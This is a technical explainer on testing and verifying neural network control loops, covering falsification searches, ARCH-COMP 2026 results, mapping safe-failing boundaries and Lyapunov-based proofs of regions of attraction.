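Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the results so far. For each untested condition, the model predicts a robustness value and an uncertainty, and the next simulation tests a condition where the predicted robustness is low or the uncertainty is high. This suits slow simulators, because the extra calculation takes little time compared with a simulation.

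Another way to run fewer simulations is to search a faster approximation of the system, called a surrogate. ARIsTEO, built for models that take hours to simulate once, fits a simple model to a few runs, searches it for failures, and checks them on the original model. If a failure doesn't occur there, ARIsTEO uses that run to improve the surrogate. FlexiFal does something similar with decision trees. NeuralExplorer and its successor NExG instead train a network to predict how a small change in the starting state shifts the later trajectory, then use the network to steer runs toward a chosen target, which can be an unsafe state.

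Knowledge of the plant can also help testers choose starting states. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) computes a set of states from which some controller could keep a car in its lane, then samples starting states from the edge of that set, where there is little room for error. These states helped expose failures early in a run, while searching over road profiles tended to find failures caused by persistent disturbances.

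### Following the gradient

If the simulator can compute how the robustness value changes with each input, the search can change the inputs in the direction that lowers the value fastest. On the three-neuron loop, the value of a run is the smallest 1 − |x| along it. The value is 0.8 from a start at 0.2 and 0.7 from a start at 0.3, so the search increases the start towards the spike and finds a failure just above 3/7. From a start at 0.8, the search moves away from the spike and stops at 1, where the value is zero, without finding a failure. Negative starts end at −1 in the same way. With short enough steps, the search succeeds from starts between 0 and 4/7, about 29% of the interval. That is much better than 3.8%, but each attempt takes several simulations, and one attempt is not enough because most starts don't lead to a failure.

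Yaghoubi and Fainekos therefore combine gradient steps with random sampling or simulated annealing, which supply new starting points. The robustness value is computed using minima and maxima, so it has kinks where no gradient exists. To handle these, their method finds the instant that determines the value and the nearest point at which the requirement would fail, then changes the starting state and inputs to bring the trajectory closer to that point at that instant. In run A, it would try to lower the aircraft at 9 seconds. The method needs linear approximations of the closed loop along the trajectory, which common engineering software can produce. It does not handle networks with non-smooth activations such as ReLU. In their case study, it found failures where black-box searches found none.

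Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems*, use gradients to estimate a region of attraction. They adapt projected gradient descent, a standard way to find small image changes that fool a classifier. For a target at zero, the search looks for the start ξ in an ellipsoid of size r that leaves the state furthest from zero after T steps. Each update is

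ξₖ₊₁ = Π(ξₖ + α∇L(ξₖ)),

where L(ξ) is the squared distance from the target at step T, α is the step size, and Π moves any point that has left the ellipsoid back into it. If the largest distance found is below a small threshold, the method tries a larger ellipsoid; otherwise it tries a smaller one. It keeps the largest that passes.

The method also works when a policy steers from camera images. There is no usable formula for how the image depends on the state, so the search cannot use backpropagation. Instead, it estimates the gradient by slightly changing each variable of the starting state in turn and simulating again. A plant with four state variables therefore needs five simulations per gradient, regardless of image size.

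The result is neither an inner nor an outer estimate, because the search may miss a failing start inside the ellipsoid and the true region may extend outside it. The search can miss failures in the three-neuron loop because every start outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 reaches exactly zero in one step, so L is flat there and gives the search no direction. Havens and colleagues warn of a similar problem when T is too large. They also offer a faster update that searches only the surface of the ellipsoid, because they expect the worst starts to lie there. For r = 1 in the three-neuron loop, that surface consists of −1 and 1, which are both safe, so the update would miss all the failures between them. They report good estimates in many of their simulations, but the faster update is risky for a policy whose region may have holes.

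### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing keeps a trained controller fixed and uses reinforcement learning to train a second policy, which chooses disturbances that make the controller fail. In this learning problem, the state is the simulator's state and the action is the next disturbance. The simulator can be a black box, as long as the search can load a state, advance one step, and check whether the run has ended or failed.

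The reward favours likely failures over freak ones. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, define it as

- 0 when the system fails,
- log p(a) for an ordinary step with disturbance a,
- −α − β·Dist when the run ends without a failure, where Dist measures how far the system still was from failing.

If the disturbances are independent, the probability of a sequence is the product of the individual probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the log p(a) terms. The failure with the highest total reward is therefore the most likely one. The constants α and β are very large, so the search first learns to cause any failure and then looks for a more likely one.

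The system under test was a simulated Cessna taxiing at 5 m/s. A small network with 32 ReLU neurons steered it using one camera image per second, reduced to 8 by 16 grey pixels. In 400 ordinary simulations from random positions and headings, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. The stress test added noise to the images and counted a failure when the aircraft strayed more than 10 m from the centreline.

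At each step, the search chose only the size of the noise and whether to push the steering left or right. Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks, then found the pixel changes within that size that moved the steering command furthest in that direction. This reduced each action from 128 pixel changes to one number, because searching over all 128 would have been impractical.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, the search found no failure when each pixel could change by up to 0.027, but it found one at 0.028. At 0.04, constantly pushing the steering left was enough to drive the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035, constant pushing did not work, but the search found that turning the aircraft right first and then swinging it sharply left did. Random noise of the same size never moved the aircraft more than 5 m from the centre, even though the researchers used the strongest of 5,000 noise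 patterns at each step.

Which failure counts as most likely depends heavily on the assumed probabilities. The study used a bell curve, which gave small disturbances a higher probability than large ones. The failure at 0.04 took 11 steps and had a log-likelihood of −98, while the failure at 0.028 took 26 steps and had a log-likelihood of −126. The first scored higher because it was shorter, even though each of its steps was less likely. Nobody had measured how often real cameras produce such noise, so the ranking is weak evidence of which failure would happen first at an airport.

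The failures revealed a specific weakness. The noise darkened the lines at the taxiway's edges, and the aircraft crossed the centre between the painted dashes. When the researchers replayed the disturbance policy from other positions along the taxiway, only trajectories that crossed between dashes reached the edge.

The likelihood of a failure does not affect whether a starting position is in the feasible region. If the stated bound on pixel noise is 0.028 or more, one noise sequence that makes the controller fail from a starting position is enough to exclude that position. Positions from which the aircraft survived the replay may also be outside the region, because another sequence could cause a failure there.

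### What the 2026 competition found

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, has a falsification category. In 2026, eight tools took part: ARIsTEO, ATheNA, CRLFal, FalCAuN, FlexiFal, ForeSee, GLLMPro and Ψ-TaLiRo. The rules required 10 runs per requirement with at most 1,500 simulations each. The organisers also reported results for uniform random sampling and reran the submitted counterexamples where their checking software allowed it.

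Two of the benchmarks have neural controllers. In the first, a network moves a levitating magnet to a reference position that can change during the run. If the magnet is further from the reference than a set tolerance, it must return to within the tolerance in at most 2 seconds and then stay there for 1 second. The tolerance is 0.005 plus a fraction β of the reference. A larger β makes the requirement easier to meet, so failures are harder to find. In the version below, the reference takes three constant values in turn, so the search covers only three numbers.

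| Searcher | Runs that found a failure, β = 0.03 | Mean simulations | Runs that found a failure, β = 0.04 | Mean simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 10 of 10 | 277 | 4 of 10 | 358 |
| ARIsTEO (surrogate) | 10 of 10 | 129 | 1 of 10 | 305 |
| ForeSee (tree search over the formula) | 10 of 10 | 127 | 5 of 10 | 809 |
| GLLMPro (language model) | 10 of 10 | 158 | 10 of 10 | 170 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) | 10 of 10 | 76 | 0 of 10 | – |

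The means count only successful runs, and the organisers' software did not confirm ARIsTEO's or ATheNA's results on this benchmark. ATheNA had the lowest mean at β = 0.03, 53 simulations, but reported no result at β = 0.04. Ψ-TaLiRo came second at β = 0.03 and found nothing at β = 0.04, where random sampling succeeded in four runs. Part of the reason may be its simulation limit, because it shared 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model while other tools could use that many for each. Even so, a team that relied on Ψ-TaLiRo alone would have missed the controller's failures in all 10 searches at β = 0.04.

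The second neural benchmark is a steam condenser with a recurrent network, which has internal memory. The condenser's pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds while the input varies between 3.99 and 4.01. Neither random sampling nor any tool that tried this benchmark found a failure.

GLLMPro uses GPT-5 to propose test inputs based on the requirement and the robustness values of earlier tests. On a requirement that a car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, it found a failure with the first simulation in all 10 runs, while random sampling, ARIsTEO and ATheNA found none in 10 runs. The tool kept the original signal names, so GPT-5 probably proposed full throttle. The names would help less with inputs whose effects are hard to guess.

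The allowed shape of the input can matter as much as the search method. For a requirement about how long the car stays in first gear, random sampling found a failure in one run out of 10 when participants could choose their own signal shapes. When the rules allowed the throttle and brake to jump only every 5 seconds, it found one in all 10 runs, after about 20 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues decline to name a winner because the tools covered different benchmarks and some needed a lot of tuning. ATheNA's team, for example, studied each model and wrote a hint about where its failures might lie.

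One method, Part-X, also estimated what share of the search space fails. It divides the space into boxes, fits a statistical model in each, and reports 95% confidence bounds on that share. These bounds would be most useful where no search finds a failure. For the condenser with constrained inputs, the upper bound was 0.0027%.

But some of the other bounds can't be right. For a requirement that five cars keep more than 7.5 m apart, Part-X found failures in 9 of 10 runs with free inputs and all 10 with constrained ones, yet it reported an upper bound of zero in both cases. For the F-16, it found no failures and again reported zero, while four other entries found crashes in all 10 runs. The organisers confirmed Part-X's five-car failures but could not yet check the F-16 crashes. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse the bounds in depth. The fitted models probably smoothed over very small failing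 regions, in which case the 95% confidence holds only if the models fit.

### Checking one step instead of a whole run

Falsification tools simulate whole runs. A different approach first computes a set S of safe states, for each of which some allowed command keeps the next state in S. It then checks whether the network's command does this for every state in S. If so, the loop never leaves S once it starts there, and all of S belongs to the controller's feasible region. The check only needs to cover a single time step, which reduces the closed-loop problem to a question about the network's inputs and outputs.

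*Compositional code-level safety verification for automated driving controllers* (Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this to cruise control and lane keeping. The cruise controllers included a network with one hidden layer of 30 neurons. A general-purpose software checker timed out on it, but Marabou found a counterexample in about a minute. The whole procedure, including checks on the supporting code, took 21 minutes. In the counterexample, the car in front brakes hard, the gap is too short, and the network brakes slightly less than it could.

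Their lane-keeping controllers were conventional, but a separate lane-keeping study applied the same kind of check to neural network controllers. It found counterexamples for three networks within minutes, even where the networks had matched a model predictive controller in ordinary driving.

A violation does not always mean that the car will crash, because S can be smaller than the set of states from which the controller is safe. The late-braking car from the first section brakes at 3 m/s² once the gap has shrunk to 25 m. An analyst might cautiously assume braking of only 2 m/s², so that S contains the states where v² is at most 4 times the gap. At a closing speed of 11 m/s, S then requires a gap of at least 30.25 m. If the car starts 31 m away, it does not brake yet, so after 0.1 seconds the gap is 29.9 m and the car has left S. The check reports a violation, but the car starts braking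 at 25 m, needs only 20.2 m to match speeds, and ends with 4.8 m to spare.

At 14 m/s and 33 m, the same controller leaves even the exact largest feasible region F* within 0.1 seconds, after which a crash is unavoidable. Nenchev and colleagues note that their check is complete (able to prove every safe controller safe) only if S is exact.

False alarms can also arise from assumptions about disturbances. If S has to allow for any bend in the road at any moment, it leaves out states that would be safe for a car with information about the road ahead. *On the Value of Preview Information For Safety Control* (2021) shows this in a lane-keeping simulation where a supervisor corrected the steering to keep the car in a safe set. The car left the lane at the second time step when the set ignored upcoming disturbances, but stayed in the lane when the set used five steps of preview. Including the road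 ahead also reduced false alarms in the lane-keeping study with three networks.

Simulating the closed loop from the reported state shows that the counterexample is real if the car crashes under some permitted disturbance. If the car doesn't crash, the alarm may be false, but a different disturbance or a longer run could still end in a crash.

### What a counterexample settles

A real counterexample permanently excludes its operating condition from the feasible region, no matter how many tests the controller passes elsewhere or from the same start under milder disturbances. This result applies only to the controller, requirement and simulator tested, and a mistake in the simulator can produce a failure that the real plant would not have. If small changes in the start cause only small changes in the run, starts close to the counterexample fail too. Run B went 40 m below ground, so a tiny change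 in its starting angle would not prevent the failure. Finding how far the failing area extends takes more tests around the counterexample.

A search that finds no failures rules out no conditions and confirms only those it ran. Havens and colleagues explain that one bad start is enough to show that one of their ellipsoids extends outside the region, so the search need not find the worst one. Confirming that the ellipsoid lies inside the region would require finding the true maximum over all starts, which gradient methods can't guarantee.

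Passing 1,500 tests chosen by an optimiser is weaker statistical evidence than passing 1,500 random tests, because the optimiser chose each test based on the previous one. The steam condenser's controller may never fail for inputs between 3.99 and 4.01, or it may fail for a pattern of inputs that none of the tools tried.

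## How is the boundary between safe and failing conditions mapped from tests?

A falsification search can stop at its first crash, but mapping the boundary requires correctly classifying every condition as safe or failing. The most useful tests for this are those whose outcome is hard to predict. Another crash in the middle of a known failing area adds little, as does another successful run far from any failure.

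Statisticians call this task level-set estimation. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) describes the goal as quickly finding all regions where a function lies above or below a threshold. For a controller, the function is a safety margin, such as the robustness value used in falsification, and the threshold is zero.

### How a Gaussian process labels untested conditions

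Bayesian optimisation often uses a Gaussian process as its statistical model, and the same model can map the boundary between safe and failing conditions. It uses a kernel, a formula for how closely the results at two conditions are related, given the distance between them. From the tests so far, the model computes a predicted margin μ and a standard deviation σ for each untested condition. The method labels a condition safe when μ − βσ is positive, failing when μ + βσ is negative, and undecided otherwise. With β = 2, the band from μ − βσ to μ + βσ contains the true margin at any one condition with about 95% probability, if the model is right. The probability that all the bands contain their true margins is lower.

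A common rule, called Straddle, places the next test where βσ − |μ| is largest. This score is high where the model's uncertainty σ is large and the predicted margin μ is close to zero. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (Betti, Chatzi and Tiso, 2026) compares Straddle with a simpler rule that picks the point with the largest σ, which spreads tests over the whole space regardless of where the boundary is.

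Some versions add a tolerance, ε. In *Active learning for level set estimation under input uncertainty and its extensions* (2019), a point counts as above the threshold h once μ − β^½σ exceeds h − ε, so the search can finish without settling cases very close to the boundary. With a threshold of zero and a tolerance of 1 m, a car that crashes by half a metre could be labelled safe. A cautious tester would raise the threshold by at least the tolerance.

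### Four tests on a friction axis

The late-braking car from the first section closes on the car ahead at 14 m/s and brakes when the gap reaches 25 m. Suppose the friction coefficient x varies from 0.3 to 0.7 and the car brakes at 10x m/s². The margin is the gap left when the two cars' speeds match. It equals 25 − 9.8/x metres and is negative if the car has crashed. The tester does not know this formula and can only run simulations.

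In one of the simplest Gaussian processes, the predicted margin follows a straight line between neighbouring tests, and

σ = 10·√(d₁d₂/(d₁ + d₂)) metres,

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances to the nearest test on each side. The constant 10 expresses how fast the tester expects the margin to vary. The tester starts with both ends of the axis, considers nine friction values spaced 0.05 apart, and sets β to 2.

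| Newest result | Labelled failing | Undecided | Labelled safe | Predicted boundary | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7.7 m at 0.30 and 11.0 m at 0.70 | 0.30–0.35 | 0.40–0.55 | 0.60–0.70 | 0.464 | 0.45 |
| 3.2 m at 0.45 | 0.30–0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45–0.70 | 0.406 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 m at 0.40 | 0.30–0.35 | none | 0.40–0.70 | 0.394 | none |

After the first two tests, the model predicts a margin of −0.7 m at a friction of 0.45, with σ = 3.1 m. The score is 5.5 there, 4.7 at 0.50 and lower elsewhere, so the next test is at 0.45. The car passes with 3.2 m to spare, better than predicted, so the predicted boundary moves towards lower friction. Only 0.40 is still undecided. Four tests are enough to label all nine friction values correctly, and the predicted boundary of 0.394 is close to the true value of 0.392.

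This treats every test as taking the same time, but on a test track, changing the road surface takes much longer than changing the speed. Kearns and colleagues plan a fixed number of samples to balance the final error against the distance travelled between samples. On real air-quality data, their method had about a fifth of the error of competing algorithms at less than half the cost.

### Maps from passes and failures alone

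Many tests return only a pass or a fail. A classifier can then draw the boundary directly. Betti and colleagues use a support vector machine, which computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

Here yᵢ is 1 if test i passed and −1 if it failed, K is a kernel that shrinks with distance, and training chooses the weights αᵢ and the offset b. The predicted boundary is where f = 0. Most weights are usually zero, so only tests near the boundary affect its shape.

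Choosing each new test where |f| is smallest tends to bunch tests along one stretch of the boundary. Betti and colleagues instead simulate points that slide along the estimated boundary with momentum, then test a well-spread selection of them. They scored each map by the largest distance between the estimated boundary and the true one. On a wavy two-dimensional boundary, the smallest-|f| rule scored worse than random sampling because it missed whole stretches. On a boundary with even tighter waves, random sampling beat every other method at first, probably because the early estimates were too poor to guide the choice of tests.

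### Bayesian Safety Validation

In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) adapt the Gaussian process to pass/fail results. They assign each test a failure probability just below 1 if it failed or just above 0 if it passed, convert these probabilities to log-odds, and fit the process to the log-odds. Converting the predictions back to probabilities gives an estimated failure probability f̂(x) for each condition x, and the predicted boundary is where f̂(x) = 0.5.

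In each round, three rules choose one test each:

- Exploration picks a condition with high uncertainty σ.
- Boundary refinement picks a high value of f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ. The first term peaks at 0.25 on the predicted boundary and falls to 0.09 where f̂ is 0.1 or 0.9.
- Failure sampling draws a condition at random from the predicted failing region, favouring conditions that occur often in operation.

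Exploration and boundary refinement also favour common conditions at first, but this preference fades over the rounds.

The researchers checked the method on invented problems with known answers. In one, the failing region is two separate squares. With 999 tests, the method's map matched the true region to the precision reported, while maps built from random, evenly spread or grid tests were wrong over 0.7% to 1.1% of the domain.

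A second experiment on the squares allowed only 90 tests and switched the rules on and off.

| Rules used | Domain labelled correctly | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 98.0% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 96.0% | 94% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 98.0% | 18% |
| All three | 97.8% | 4% |

Boundary refinement alone seems to have concentrated on one square and neglected the other. Its 96% is only slightly better than the 95% or so that a map showing no failures would score, since the squares fill only about 5% of the domain. The table also gives little support for concentrating on the boundary when tests are scarce, because exploration alone produced as accurate a map as any combination.

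The case study tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. A flight simulator generated the images for glide slopes from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The network failed to detect the runway in 571 of 999 tests, and these failures fell in several separate areas of the chart of slope and distance. The 57% failure rate is high because the tests were chosen to search for failures. Weighting each approach by its assumed frequency gave an estimated failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, 999 ordinary random tests would have found about six failures.

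Nobody knows the true boundary for this network, so Moss and colleagues could not measure the map's accuracy. They also tested the network on individual images, with no aircraft responding to its output, so the map shows where the network fails to detect the runway, not where a landing would fail.

### NASA's map of a taxiing controller

NASA's SYSAI software maps the boundary for a complete closed loop. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) applies it to a simulated aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple controller turns these estimates into rudder commands. The margin depends on the largest distance from the centreline during the run.

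SYSAI's statistical model is a tree that splits the condition space into parts and fits a simple model in each. The software updates the tree as results arrive and concentrates new tests near the predicted safety boundary. It can then describe the safe region with geometric shapes, which an engineer can read even when the space has many dimensions. According to Moss and colleagues, an earlier version of this approach fitted the boundary with shapes from a fixed dictionary. Such a description is easy to check against a specification, but it would omit any hole that none of the shapes can represent.

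The maps covered several pairs of conditions:

- For starting position and heading, He and colleagues drew a closed boundary around the starts from which the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline.
- For camera brightness and contrast, each run lasted 1,500 images. The boundary was curved, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would not describe it well. In most failed runs, the aircraft veered left and eventually drove onto the grass.
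- For dirt on the lens, a black square of 10 pixels had little effect in most positions. It greatly increased the error in some, mainly near the horizon and the front wheel.

The success rate also depended on the time of day. It was high from about 9 a.m., the time of the training images, until 1 p.m. It then dropped sharply because the wing cast a shadow on the runway. A tester who assumed that time of day affected only brightness might not have expected such a sudden drop.

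One run in the brightness tests failed because the engine ran out of fuel and the aircraft never left the start of the runway. If the model had treated that failure as an effect of brightness, it would have wrongly marked part of the map as failing.

### 30,187 tests of conventional control loops

A dense set of tests can produce a map without a statistical model. In *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2023) tested the altitude control of a small drone and a light aircraft, and five versions of a motor's position control. The controllers were conventional, not learned. Because the engineers' guarantees assumed linear behaviour, the maps show where each loop stopped behaving linearly, but they do not directly show where it broke a requirement.

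In each test, the system had to follow a repeating signal. The researchers varied the signal's shape (steps, ramps, trapezoids and triangles), size and frequency. For the drone, the signals were up to 6 m high and repeated between 0.1 and 2 times a second. They measured distortion as the strength of new frequencies in the output, relative to the command. At each frequency, they first used a binary search with sine waves to find the size at which distortion reached 15%. They then spread tests of the other shapes below that limit. In total, they ran 30,187 simulations, including 1,124 for the drone and over 5,000 for each version of the motor.

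The binary search relies on distortion growing with the size of the signal, and the researchers expected it to grow with frequency too. The maps showed exceptions to both. Above one cycle a second, the drone's motors were at their limits almost constantly, but many tests showed little distortion because the drone barely responded to such fast commands. In the motor, large, slow signals caused high distortion because they pushed the position sensor to the end of its range, and the controller could not bring it back.

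The choice of margin also affected the results. In some ramp tests the drone hit the ground, but the distortion measure stayed low because the impact added no new frequencies. Other checks in the study detected these runs. Mandrioli and colleagues say that far fewer tests would have led to similar conclusions, which suggests that choosing tests adaptively would save a lot of work.

### How smoothness hides failures

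Four tests were enough for the friction axis because the model assumes the margin changes gradually. Suppose the car's network has learned to release the brakes when friction is between 0.56 and 0.58, so the car crashes there, but none of the four tests falls in that band. At 0.57, the model predicts a margin of 7.0 m with σ = 2.5 m, so μ − 2σ is about 2 m and the method labels the condition safe.

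Assuming a rougher margin helps only a little. If the constant in the formula for σ is 15 instead of 10, the method leaves the condition at 0.57 undecided after the same four tests, but labels it safe again after one more passing test at 0.50.

In most kernels, a length scale ℓ sets how far a test's influence reaches. The widely used squared-exponential kernel assumes a very smooth function, so at a distance of ℓ/10 from a single test, only 10% of the original uncertainty remains. With the rougher kernel that Moss and colleagues chose, 43% remains. With either kernel, a failing pocket much narrower than ℓ can easily be labeled safe if the tests around it pass. Fitting ℓ to the results does not solve this, because tests that missed the pocket make the margin look smooth.

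Neural policies can have such pockets even when they are continuous, as in the three-neuron loop, whose failing intervals become arbitrarily narrow. Other policies are discontinuous. For example, a policy that chooses the highest-scoring of several manoeuvres may switch from braking to overtaking at a certain speed, and the margin may drop from 3 m to −5 m there. Betti and colleagues point out that the margin may then never equal zero, even though there is a clear boundary between passing and failing. A smooth model replaces the jump with a slope and can put the boundary in the wrong place.

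Betti and colleagues compared mapping methods on simulators with jumps. In one, a disc rolls over a track with two dips between bouncy walls, and the task is to predict which dip it stops in. The launch speed, rolling friction and bounce of the walls varied. They ran each method 200 times with up to 250 simulations per run, and scored the maps by F1, which is 1 for a perfect map and falls with both missed conditions and false ones. A Gaussian process with the Straddle rule did well early on but never reached 0.97, while the classifiers did. On a model of a genetic switch with four varying parameters, the Gaussian process never reached 0.95. The method that slides along the boundary was the only one to reach 0.99 in more than a negligible share of runs.

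Neither simulator contained a learned controller, so the scores may not apply to one. But a robot that collides with objects has jumps similar to the disc's, so a classifier is the safer first choice for mapping its boundary.

### Finding the pockets that a map misses

Local refinement handles jumps because it doesn't predict a margin. Betti and colleagues describe a method from 2014 that adds a test on the estimated boundary only if the new point is at least a set distance from all earlier tests and has both passes and failures nearby. This locates a known boundary more precisely, however abrupt it is. On the friction axis, the method would add tests around 0.39 but none around 0.57, where every nearby test has passed.

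Non-stationary models let the margin vary quickly in one part of the space and slowly in another. Treed Gaussian processes do this by dividing the space and fitting a separate process in each part, and SYSAI's trees work similarly. Betti and colleagues warn that such models scale poorly to many dimensions and need more computation as the jumps become more numerous or complex. The divisions also have to be inferred from data, so the model has no basis for treating a pocket differently if no test has landed in it.

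The sliding method has the same limit. Betti and colleagues acknowledge that it refines boundaries found by the initial tests and has no obvious way to discover a separate one. The remedy is to reserve some tests for a separate search, either with falsification tools or at random, and add any failures to the map. Suppose such a search finds the crash at 0.57 and records a margin of −5 m. The friction model then predicts failures from about 0.50 to 0.61, a range nearly six times as wide as the true pocket. Further tests would narrow this range. A random search of 20 tests would miss the pocket 36% of the time, because the pocket takes up only 5% of the axis.

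## When can a Lyapunov function prove a region of attraction?

A Lyapunov function can rule out failures from untested states because its conditions apply to every state in a region. It is somewhat like an energy that decreases until the system settles at its target. The proof covers all future time, whereas reachable sets usually cover a fixed period.

### The Lyapunov conditions

Put the target at x = 0 and let the closed loop follow ẋ = f(x), where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. A function V is a Lyapunov function on a set D around the target if

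- V(0) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D;
- V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 everywhere in D except at 0.

V̇ is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. For a controller that acts in discrete steps, the second condition becomes V(x⁺) < V(x), where x⁺ is the next state.

A level set of V contains all states where V(x) ≤ c for some number c. As *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* sets out, a closed and bounded level set inside D is an inner estimate of the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts in this set can't leave it, because V would have to rise above c. In the part of the set beyond any fixed distance from the target, V falls at no less than some minimum rate, so the trajectory can't stay there forever and has to settle. If the set were unbounded, the trajectory could drift away forever while V fell more and more slowly. These conditions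 don't prove that every start in D settles, because a trajectory can leave D while V is still falling, and V may rise outside D.

If the level set also lies inside C, the set of states that break no requirement now, every trajectory that starts in the level set settles without breaking a requirement.

With discrete steps, the state can jump out of D and land where V is low but nobody has checked the conditions. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore surround the box they have verified with a larger box that contains every possible next state. They find the lowest value of V in the region between the two boxes and set c just below it.

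### One equation with a range of parameters

Take ẋ = −x + θx³, where θ is a fixed positive parameter. The first term pulls the state towards zero and the second pushes it away. With V = x²/2,

V̇ = xẋ = −x²(1 − θx²),

which is negative when x is not zero and |x| < 1/√θ. Here the Lyapunov function gives the exact region. At |x| = 1/√θ the two terms cancel and the state stays where it is, and from further out it runs away. The region shrinks from |x| < 2 at θ = 0.25 to |x| < 1 at θ = 1 and |x| < 0.5 at θ = 4.

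Suppose an engineer knows only that θ is between 0.25 and 4. A common Lyapunov function is a single V that decreases for every θ in the range. V = x²/2 meets this condition only for |x| < 0.5, so it proves only that region for the whole range. The engineer only has to check θ = 4, because V̇ increases with θ. On a chart of x against θ, the true region has an area of 6 and the proved strip has an area of 3.75, which is 62.5% of the true region.

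A parameter-dependent Lyapunov function can change with θ. The function V(x, θ) = θx²/2 is below 1/2 exactly when |x| < 1/√θ, so it proves the whole region. That region is not convex in (x, θ). The state settles from x = 1.9 at θ = 0.25 and from x = 0.4 at θ = 4, but not from the midpoint, x = 1.15 at θ = 2.125, where |x| must be below 0.69.

The larger region depends on θ staying constant. From x = 1 at θ = 0.25, the state takes 0.8 seconds to fall to 0.5. If θ jumps to 4 before then and stays there, the state diverges. The common function covers every start with |x| < 0.5, however θ varies within its range, because V decreases at every value θ takes. A parameter-dependent function therefore suits a quantity that stays fixed during a run, such as a payload, while a common one suits a quantity that can change at any time. Some systems settle for each fixed value of a parameter but diverge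 when it switches between values, so they have no common Lyapunov function.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, outline how to train a common neural function for a range of parameters, but they do not test the method. If the equations of motion are affine in the parameters and the range is a box, then at each state it is enough to check V̇ at the corners of the box. Otherwise, the verifier has to treat the parameters as extra dimensions.

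### Training the controller and the proof together

For a neural controller, engineers rarely know a formula for V, so they train a second network to serve as V. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Start from a linear controller. Training both networks from random weights often fails, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli first train the policy to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear approximation of the plant. They then train V for that policy.
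2. Train both networks on sampled states. The loss at each state is relu(V(x⁺) − V(x) + δ), which is zero when V falls by at least the margin δ.
3. Search for violations, usually by following the gradient of V(x⁺) − V(x) uphill, and add them to the training states. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* also offers two other searches, a network trained to generate violations and a swarm of moving test points that needs no gradients.
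4. When the search finds nothing, run a verifier that covers every state in the region. If it returns a counterexample, add that to the training states and go back to step 2.

The search in step 3 takes much less computation than falsification because each test covers a single time step. In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023) found that the verifier was the bottleneck, so they use it only as a last resort.

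Designing V to be positive everywhere except at the target leaves only the fall in V to verify. Ledesma Martin and Pauli do this with a Polyak–Łojasiewicz network, or PLNet,

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that changes the distance between any two points by a factor between μ and ν. V then lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2, so it can't be zero away from the target. A ratio ν/μ close to 1 also keeps the level sets nearly round.

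Chang, Roohi and Gao introduced this kind of loop in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) for linear controllers in continuous time. Wu and colleagues extended it to neural controllers that act in discrete steps. They report the first automated proofs of stability for two of their benchmarks, a pole balanced on a cart and a simplified vertical take-off aircraft. *Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) then verified controllers by bound propagation, but did not allow for disturbances.

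### How the verifiers work

Four kinds of verifier are common, and each must show that V̇ is negative throughout a region. In the example with θ = 4, this means showing that −x² + 4x⁴ < 0 whenever 0 < |x| ≤ r, for some r below 0.5.

**Sum-of-squares programming** rewrites a polynomial so that its sign is obvious. Here,

−V̇ = (1 − 4r²)x² + 4x²(r² − x²).

The first term is positive when x is not zero, and the second can't be negative when |x| ≤ r, so V falls. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization, finds such decompositions automatically. The plant, controller and V must all be expressed as polynomial equations or inequalities. A ReLU can be, because y = relu(z) exactly when y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. But each neuron adds a variable, and large semidefinite programs are slow to solve and sensitive to numerical error.

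**SMT solvers** (satisfiability modulo theories) search for a state that violates the condition and return a proof if none exists. The solver dReal, which many of these studies use, computes guaranteed ranges over boxes. On the box from 0.3 to 0.45, −x² is at most −0.090 and 4x⁴ is at most 0.164, so their sum, V̇, is at most 0.074. That bound does not rule out a violation, although V̇ never rises above −0.038 there. Splitting the box at 0.375 and then at 0.4125 gives three smaller boxes with upper bounds of −0.011, −0.025 and −0.006, which completes the proof. Rewriting the formula as −x²(1 − 4x²) gives an upper bound of −0.017 on the original box, so no splitting is needed.

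Such solvers can handle sines and the smooth activation function tanh. If a box still fails the check once it is smaller than a set tolerance, the solver reports a violation, which may be a false alarm.

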